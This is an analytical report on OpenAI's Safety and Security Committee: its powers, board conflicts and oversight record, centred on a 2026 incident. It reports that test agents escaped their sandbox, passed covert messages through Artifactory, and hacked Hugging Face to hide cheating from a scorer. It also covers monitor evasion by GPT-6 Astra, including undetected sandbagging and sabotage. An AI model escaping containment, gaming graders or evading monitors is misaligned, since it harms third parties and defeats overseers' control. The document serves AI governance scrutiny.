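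A nonprofit registered in Delaware and based in California controls OpenAI, and both states supervise charities. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so in theory Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represented all of humanity in the negotiations.

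Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert the nonprofit into a for-profit corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussion with the two states.

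OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California on October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day on very similar terms. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized". Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

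### The committee's powers on paper

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee on the nonprofit's board, outside the new company's control. The committee retains the authority that the board gave it on September 15, 2024, the day before OpenAI announced that Altman and the department heads were leaving the committee. Because the new company is a separate legal entity, the nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

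The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the model is below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's own rules. This power is useful because the tests behind a threshold can underestimate a model's abilities, as METR thought its tests of o1 had probably done. A committee bound by the thresholds would have to allow a release on results like these, but OpenAI's committee can delay the release until somebody has run better tests.

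The agreements also largely settle a question left open in 2024, whether the committee could halt a release without the full board. Both states describe the power to halt a release as the committee's, and neither makes it depend on the board's agreement. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, the agreements mainly made those powers more secure, because OpenAI had now promised a state government that it would keep them in place.

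OpenAI promised to preserve the committee's power to halt releases, but the same clause allows "material changes" to the committee's authority as long as the nonprofit tells Bonta's office beforehand. It is unclear how large a change would break the promise. The agreement also gives the committee's members no fixed terms and no protection from removal, so the board could replace them without changing the committee's powers.

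Outsiders also cannot tell how far the approval right reaches. OpenAI has published neither the 2024 board resolution nor the contract, and Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that the company had never explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. Selling a model that could help someone build a biological weapon must be one. It is less clear whether the committee must approve a risky test of an unreleased model on the company's own servers, or a cut in the number of people watching such tests. The 2024 resolution covers "model development and deployment", which favors a broad reading. But the company's managers will usually be the first to decide whether something needs the committee's approval, and if they read the phrase narrowly, the committee may never learn that there was a decision to make.

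### The mission-only rule and the duty to supply resources

On safety and security matters, the company's directors and the committee's members may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. One of those stockholders is the nonprofit itself. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put its stake at about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion at the time. Even a committee member with no seat on the company's board therefore helps run a charity that gets richer when a launch goes well, and must ignore that gain when making safety and security decisions.

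However, the rule is hard to enforce because it governs directors' reasons. Someone who wants to launch for the money can nearly always justify it by the mission, for instance by arguing that a careful developer ought to stay ahead of careless ones. That argument may be correct. A court would need minutes, emails or testimony to show that it was not the board's actual reason.

The clauses on information and resources are more concrete. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings, and he receives everything its directors receive about AI safety. This is a clear improvement on the briefings OpenAI promised in 2024. But he has no vote at those meetings, and he and the directors depend on the same managers for information.

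The company must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, this answers one of the main complaints about the 2024 committee. If Kolter wanted eight engineers to rerun a doubtful test and the company objected, the nonprofit's directors, most of whom also run the company, would decide.

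### Nine directors on two boards

The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, which would give it firm control if different people sat on the two boards. The table shows the nonprofit's directors after Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, along with the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain had listed shortly before.

| Director of the nonprofit | Also on the company's board? | Joined the safety committee | Commercial tie listed |
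|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | May 2024; left that September | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | May 2024; left that September | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | May 2024 | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | May 2024 | None |
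| Paul Nakasone | Yes | June 2024 | None |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | No | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | No | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | No | August 2024; chair since September 2024 | None |
| Paul Christiano | No | September 2026 | Joined after the list appeared |

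Nine of the eleven directors would have to remove themselves or each other for the nonprofit to discipline the company's board. The same nine could also vote to end the nonprofit's control, which lasts only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares that its own board can decide to give up. OpenAI has reportedly been planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm that the nonprofit's control and the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

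The overlap extends to the safety committee. In November 2025, Kolter was the only one of its four members without a seat on the company's board. If the other three have stayed, Christiano's arrival raised the number without a seat to two out of five, so a majority still help run the business whose releases they review.

In practice, the company's board might meet on Monday to discuss a launch that investors expect by the end of the quarter, and three of its members might meet on Wednesday as the safety committee to decide whether the model is safe. The law requires them to disregard investors' interests when safety is at issue, and some people can do that. But on Monday they may have approved a budget and a timetable on ordinary business grounds, probably without anyone there calling it a safety decision, and these could determine how many tests the staff have time to finish by Wednesday.

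The states tried to address divided loyalties through training. Directors who sit on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties to each, taught by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. The conflict remains even if the course reminds directors of their obligations. When CalMatters asked OpenAI for details of any safeguards for the nonprofit's independence, the company did not respond, according to Route Fifty.

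Some directors also have personal money at stake. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the AI chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI president Greg Brockman held shares. D'Angelo's holding matters most because OpenAI had put him on the safety committee. His shares are probably worth more if OpenAI keeps building and launching models quickly, and a committee that is supposed to slow launches down should ideally have no members with that incentive. His holding does not show that he would approve an unsafe model.

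There is a case for some overlap between the boards. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that they knew too little about the company, and a nonprofit board made up entirely of outsiders could easily have the same problem. But a few shared directors would be enough to pass information between the boards. The agreements required only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, and OpenAI has appointed no more than those two.

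### Two formal requests for delay

For more than a year after the committee gained the authority to delay a release, the public did not know whether it had ever done so. In his interview with O'Brien, published days after the agreements, Kolter said the committee could request delays "until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted or demanded changes to a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a persistent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the new commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or could turn out to be only words on paper.

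Testifying under oath in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He testified that the company had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript.

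Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee does something, and it strongly supports the claim that internal committees complement independent oversight. He gave a specific number, and he gave it in court, where a false answer could have had serious consequences. The informal delays may be more encouraging than the two formal ones. A director who keeps asking for missing data is reviewing well, and staff who expect the question will start to collect the data earlier.

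Kolter's quoted answers do not identify the models, the problems or the length of the delays, so they leave out most of what someone would need to judge how good a check the committee is. A formal request for delay could mean that the committee held back a model for three months while engineers rebuilt safeguards that did not work, or that it asked for four extra days because a report was late. It is also unclear whether the two requests came before or after October 2025, so they may provide no evidence of how the committee has behaved under the state agreements.

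The absence of pushback is also hard to interpret. The company's leaders may respect the committee enough to accept its judgment even when it disrupts their plans, or the committee may have asked only for things that were easy to accept. Its veto would be tested if the chief executive badly wanted to launch and the committee still refused, and nothing in the testimony suggests that this has happened. Kolter's wording also suggests that it has not, since he spoke of requesting delays, while the agreements let the committee require them. Making requests that everyone accepts is a good way to run a company, but it does not show what would happen if someone said no.

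Two delays cannot support the substitution claim, because Kolter's count would not include any problems that the committee never learned of. The way the number became public also counts against the claim. The committee's chair would not give it to a journalist, OpenAI had not published it, and the public learned it only because a hostile co-founder had sued. It is hard to see how the number of delays could help an attacker or a competitor, although confidentiality can be justified when a committee is discussing how a model might help an attacker. OpenAI could publish the count every year, with the length of each delay and a sentence on the kind of problem involved, and outsiders would know much more about the committee at almost no risk.

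### The compliance review of September 2026

Lawyers from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, reviewed the agreements clause by clause in September 2026 and published the result as Not For Private Gain. They are not neutral, since they had criticized the restructuring from the start and Calvin was one of the review's five signers. But they gave OpenAI credit where they found grounds for it and explained each judgment.

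They assessed twenty commitments and marked five as compliant, including the committee's power to halt releases, for which the evidence was Kolter's testimony. They marked eight more as "presumed compliant". For most of these, there was no sign of a breach, but little or no public evidence of compliance either. This group included the committee's right to approve the company's actions, because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract that was supposed to create that right. So lawyers who had followed the company closely for a year could not establish whether the safety committee's central legal power was in force. It probably was, since OpenAI had to give Bonta's office a copy of the contract, but the public cannot verify this.

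The reviewers thought OpenAI might be breaking three commitments, including the mission-only rule and the promise that independent directors would form a majority of the company's board. They questioned the first mainly because, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident alone is weak evidence of a breach, since directors can put the mission first and still make bad decisions. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI meets the second commitment under a narrow definition of independence, and the reviewers' objection is to that definition. The agreement lets the company's board decide which outside ties compromise a director.

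Their third doubt, about resources, matters most for the committee. They found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It had hired people to give away money, but only in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and it still had no chief executive. The safety committee consists of part-time directors. Without staff, they would have to review highly complex technology in their spare time, using material the company had prepared.

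The committee may have staff despite the lack of public evidence. OpenAI may have lent it engineers under the resources clause, and would have had no duty to announce it. Borrowed engineers would be much better than none, but they would presumably return to their old managers afterwards, which might influence their reports. The finding is hard to excuse because the nonprofit's board has the final say on resources. If the committee has no staff of its own, either nobody asked for them or the board did not think they were needed.

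Taylor's testimony at the same trial suggests how he, as chair of both boards, divides the work. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His description leaves out the nonprofit board's responsibility for checking that the company ensures safety, though the question was about research and it was fair to answer that research happens elsewhere.

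The review also compared OpenAI's written safety policies. OpenAI had not revised its *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025, so it still described the company before the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to stop a model that had passed the thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. The reviewers considered it a weaker version of the first, partly because it does not give the Safety Advisory Group responsibility for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. The omission matters because California can enforce the second document but not the first. The advisory group's role depends on company policy, which OpenAI can rewrite, while the board committee's role is backed by a signed agreement with a state.

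OpenAI has since dealt with one item the reviewers listed as open. The restructuring agreements gave it until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report would naturally have been due about a year later, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The reviewers had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed models, what staff it had and how it learned of safety incidents. A few pages on those subjects would answer most of their questions and most of those that Kolter's testimony left open.

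### What the attorneys general can check

California's attorney general has more access to information than the public. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company four times a year. OpenAI must provide timely information for these meetings. Any dispute over the agreement goes to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

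The committee lacked this outside enforcement in 2024. If OpenAI released a model over the committee's objection today, a state official could go to court over the broken promise. This enforcement also makes it harder to defend the claim that internal committees can replace independent oversight. OpenAI's committee is now a stronger internal check than almost any other developer has, and part of its strength comes from the state's power to sue.

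The arrangement was designed for supervising a charity, though, and it fits AI safety imperfectly. The safety committee is not required to meet the attorney general, so his office has no guaranteed contact with the directors who decide whether a model is safe. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review corporate transactions such as a change of control. The agreement does not provide for the state to examine models or test results.

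On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

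No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an attorney general with subpoena power and a right to regular meetings still could not find out what had gone wrong inside the company. Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could have used without the 2025 agreement. He sued both the company and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee its safety decisions.

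## The OpenAI incidents of 2026 as a test of the committee

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, began with a routine test. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each running copy of a model, known as an agent, worked in a sealed environment without direct internet access. In July 2026 some of these agents got out and broke into Hugging Face.

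OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Most of what the public knows about their decisions comes from a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on August 26.

### From the first signs to the restart on July 7

During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. In the first note, on May 12, an agent asked for a missing file. By May 26 agents were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and saw agents going online when they were not allowed to.

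According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board. If they didn't, the Safety and Security Committee probably didn't either, since it gets most of its information from management. But this is a guess. Lawyers for Not For Private Gain tried in September to establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, and could not. If the committee had known, it could have asked OpenAI to close the route to the internet before training continued, because its remit covers the development of models as well as their release.

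On Saturday, June 27, a monitoring tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

Part-time directors shouldn't be expected to make that decision on a Saturday, but they could have settled beforehand which kinds of alert require staff to stop a test. OpenAI wrote clearer rules for this only after the attack. For the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The alarm on June 27 was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the test if OpenAI had classed the alarm as most severe.

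The agents' activity crashed Artifactory late on July 4. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had got back onto the internet and set up a new message board.

The restart is harder to defend than the June 27 decision. OpenAI had two days to think about it and presumably suspected the agents, since it had revoked their credentials. Two groups of staff had noticed the message board by then, one in late May and one on June 27, yet the people running the July response reportedly had not heard of it. If news like this doesn't reach the managers in charge, it is unlikely to reach a committee that their superiors brief.

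A restart after a break-in is also a decision that a committee could make, because it can wait a few days. When OpenAI described this restart, it did not say who had approved it or mention the committee.

### The week before OpenAI recognized its own models

Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about whether the attacker had reached its data.

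On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own network. Agents had broken in there too and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 20 OpenAI and Hugging Face shared their findings and realized they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company went a week without knowing its agents had breached Hugging Face.

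The committee could hardly have acted during that week, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have known what to tell it, but it had an opportunity earlier. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. The company later estimated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A director could have discovered in the spring that the tests were not covered by asking which of the company's most capable models were running unmonitored, and there is no public record of whether anyone on the committee asked.

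Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. This is only weak evidence for independent oversight, because Hugging Face was the victim and was monitoring its own servers, and OpenAI's alert of July 19 might have led OpenAI to the same discovery without help. Still, outsiders clearly saw a serious failure that OpenAI's internal checks had all failed to catch.

OpenAI began to mention the committee once the attack was public. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 disclosure that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls. Three days later, a spokesperson described a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). The same sentence mentioned outside advisers, so OpenAI was again presenting the committee as a complement to outside oversight.

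In the August report, OpenAI wrote that its investigation and fixes had gone through "established safety governance processes". It included only one sentence about the committee, describing the committee's general role. OpenAI did not say when the members first heard of the problem, what they asked or whether they changed anything.

### Power over releases and oversight of testing

The committee's best-documented power is that it can halt a release, and this power was nearly useless in July, during the most serious known incident in the company's history. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. The company never meant to release it, so it would never have come up for a final review. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure its full abilities.

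The committee's right to approve the company's actions on safety and security may cover more than releases. But the contract that sets out this right is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether the company needs the committee's approval to restart a test after a break-in.

OpenAI's written policies have a similar gap. Not For Private Gain noted that the *Preparedness Framework* applies to models the company uses internally, while the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the one California can enforce, largely covers models OpenAI deploys to outsiders. After the attack, Helen Toner asked for more visibility into how AI companies use their own models internally, "not just testing before they release products", according to Forlini.

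A board committee of five directors with other jobs can't approve every experiment, since the ExploitGym runs of July alone launched tens of thousands of agents. But it could have more power over testing by approving the rules for the riskiest experiments, including what monitoring must be running, who may restart a test after a security incident, and how soon the committee must hear about the incident. That would take a few meetings a year.

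A second objection is that the warnings look obvious only in hindsight. OpenAI made this point in its technical report, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its blog post from the same day said "should" instead of "could". The hindsight defense also looks weaker because an OpenAI staff member told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while," a remark Blumenthal (2026) later quoted in a letter to the company.

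In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Oversight that starts at the release decision therefore probably comes too late at any of the leading developers.

### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let two outside AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

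METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had first said, in July, that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. According to METR, however, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could keep it from detecting that they had cheated.

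The difference matters for prevention, since hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. In its August blog post, OpenAI gave much the same explanation as METR. The inquiry shows that three visitors with good access could make sense of a very complicated event in about a week. It does not prove that they found something insiders would have missed, because OpenAI's July account was preliminary and its staff may well have worked out the explanation without help.

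The day before the agreement, METR published its view of what such an investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes those requirements, and the investigators got roughly half of what METR listed.

| Access that METR considers necessary | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that led the attack |
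| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since the behavior's origins in training were out of scope |

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. It told METR that it chose June 26 because agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's evidence supported the second reason, but METR had no mandate to check the first. Nearly all the transcripts it read were from July 7 or later. The period excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself.

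However, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the inquiry went on. It had planned a single two-day visit and at first shared about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided about 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. METR was grateful and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The choice of questions limited the inquiry more seriously than the choice of dates. All seven questions concerned the models, including what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. June 27 fell inside the agreed period, but the investigators' task did not include judging whether the staff had been right to let the test continue. The inquiry also did not examine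 the committee's oversight of the company's investigation.

OpenAI could also remove any information from the published report that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying but acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had.

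METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this had influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an outside investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for the next invitation is less independent than one with a legal right to enter.

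### Senator Blumenthal's questions about the committee

In a letter to Altman on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked most of the questions that the published reports had left open. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators any information they requested and why it had given them data for only a limited period. He cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the inquiry's terms and allowed data on only one week. METR's own description is similar, in that nearly everything it read came from the week of the attack.

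In his seventh question, Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had told the Safety and Security Committee about the breaches and what role the committee had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with outside auditors. He also asked for any committee recommendations that OpenAI had rejected or not carried out.

Blumenthal described the committee as a body that makes recommendations to the board, a description that had been out of date since September 2024. OpenAI had not done much to make the role of its main safety committee known if a senator investigating the company didn't know it had changed. A better question might have been whether the committee had ordered anything and whether the company had obeyed.

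Blumenthal asked for answers by September 24. OpenAI may have replied privately, but no reply seems to be public. On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI the same day to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to both senators by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI's report does not answer Blumenthal's question about when the committee first knew.

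Members of the House had already had a similar experience. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on August 10, and its August 31 reply largely referred him to material that OpenAI and others had published. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said it failed to answer, among other questions, how OpenAI had classified the models under its *Preparedness Framework*, on what date and by whom. The answer would show whether the company's own safety process had examined the research model before the tests began.

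OpenAI has good reason to be careful with some of the information these politicians wanted, because it could help an attacker. But OpenAI could disclose when the committee first heard about the message board without creating that risk.

### The August slowdown and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing a more capable model called Astra, which had no part in the attack. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. The company had promised to stop developing a model at that level until it had worked out further safeguards.

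On August 18, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety.

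The slowdown delayed OpenAI's work, and the company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Toner, who had argued in 2024 that self-regulation would prove unenforceable, considered the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But OpenAI did not say whether the committee had requested the pause, approved it or only been told about it. Like Anthropic's pause in November, it is therefore better evidence about the company's leaders than about the committee that is supposed to check them.

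On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the case, reports that in a test modeled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of harmful hacking requests that people had disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the older model.

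OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do poor work without being detected and could sometimes commit sabotage unnoticed. So it seemed less likely to break the rules, but more likely to escape detection if it did. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the July attack in time, but such monitoring worked less well on Astra.

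Reasonable people could have decided either way. OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaved better was fairly strong, and the evasion tests were artificial because the company had told the model to evade. But the committee exists to make this kind of decision, and it had the power to block the release. It probably reviewed the release, since Kolter had testified in May that the committee does a final review of models. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its posts of August 18, September 1 or September 3, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the members approved Astra readily or had doubts.

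The committee could also have objected on procedural grounds. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the *Preparedness Framework* contained no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI gave Astra that rating before it had added them, and was still working out its standards while it prepared the launch. In 2024 it had given the committee the job of approving its safety framework, so the members could have insisted that the rules be finished first. That would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, and a competitor might have used the time, but the committee's legal duty was to OpenAI's mission.

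### Christiano's appointment and the September pause

Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, the day of Blumenthal's letter and six days after Astra's release. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI act in line with human interests. He was also advising the US government's AI testing center, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This dealt with a conflict of interest, but it also meant that the testing center lost some of his help.

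Christiano was unusually blunt for a new director, writing that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. Management is unlikely to have chosen this message, which suggests that he will speak his mind on the committee.

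Christiano also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. His view that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" is hard to reconcile with the claim that internal committees can replace independent oversight. By that standard, having a well-qualified critic, even Christiano himself, on a confidential committee is not enough reason to trust the company, because outsiders can't check the committee's work.

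By that standard, OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 is uneven. Outsiders could check a good deal about the attack, because Hugging Face published its own technical account and METR had read the transcripts. For the August pause, they had to rely mostly on OpenAI's word. They could check almost nothing about the committee's work, which may have been excellent.

Eleven days after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, this time because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. In a November post on managing frontier AI risk, the company said it now ran frontier training without live internet access and could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had also begun to require a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and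 another before release. The first review comes earlier than the release decisions the committee is best known for, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in research testing, which comes before both reviews.

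## Internal red teams and safety staff in 2026

OpenAI's new reviews depend on test results that come mostly from the company's own employees. A director who wants to know whether a model can hack into a bank has to rely on the people who spent weeks trying to make it do so. The treatment of such people at OpenAI became the subject of a public dispute in the second half of 2026.

### From assignment to report

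An internal red team usually starts with a question from a manager or from the company's safety policy. Suppose the question is whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. The work might go like this:

1. The testers and the manager agree on which version of the model to test, what tools it may use and when the answer is due.
2. The testers get a copy of the model with its safeguards reduced, because a model that refuses to help reveals little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.
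3. They build an imitation of the network and let the model attack it many times, changing its instructions and tools when it gets stuck.
4. They read the transcripts to find out why attempts failed, since a bug in the test can look like a lack of skill.
5. They try to trick the finished model, with its safeguards on, into giving the same help.
6. They report what they found, engineers fix what they can, and the testers try again.

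A committee will usually see only a summary of this. If the model succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts, the summary might give a success rate of 6%, below a threshold of 10%. But a tester who read the transcripts might know that ten other attempts failed only because the imitation network crashed, and that the true rate could be as high as 26%. The directors would learn this only if they asked for the transcripts or the tester made sure they heard about it.

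Other staff may weigh the results first. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI at 90% for having an advisory committee on risk, the Safety Advisory Group, while Meta and Naver got 25% for looser arrangements. The highest score for having people in the company who advise and challenge management was only 50%, shared by OpenAI and G42. On paper, at least, developers have put more thought into collecting advice than into making sure someone challenges management.

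### How outside testers compare

Published accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic show how the position of outside testers differs from that of employees.

| | Internal red team | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Models during training, internal records and colleagues | Whatever the developer grants; METR could not run the research model that led the Hugging Face attack |
| Time | Weeks or months, often with a launch date approaching | Six days on site for the Hugging Face inquiry; 30 days for reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
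| Choice of questions | Managers and the company's safety policy | The developer and the testers agree on them |
| Freedom to publish | Only with the company's permission | OpenAI could remove most nonpublic information; Anthropic's reviewers may publish all but confidential details |
| Job security | The company can dismiss them | The company cannot dismiss them, but need not invite them back |

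Insiders have more access and time than outside reviewers. An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025 suggests how much access matters. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's inner workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

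Outside testers often have only the access the fourth team had. But the other three teams succeeded because of what they could examine, and a developer could let outsiders examine the same things. Outsiders' main advantage is that the company does not employ them, and it would be much harder to give employees that independence.

Later in 2025, Anthropic let both its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and an outside organization, METR, review its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. Both broadly accepted that the risk was very low, though METR disputed some of the reasoning. One case of broad agreement proves little about whether internal review can replace independent oversight, but developers could easily run more comparisons like this one.

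### The dispute over the Preparedness team

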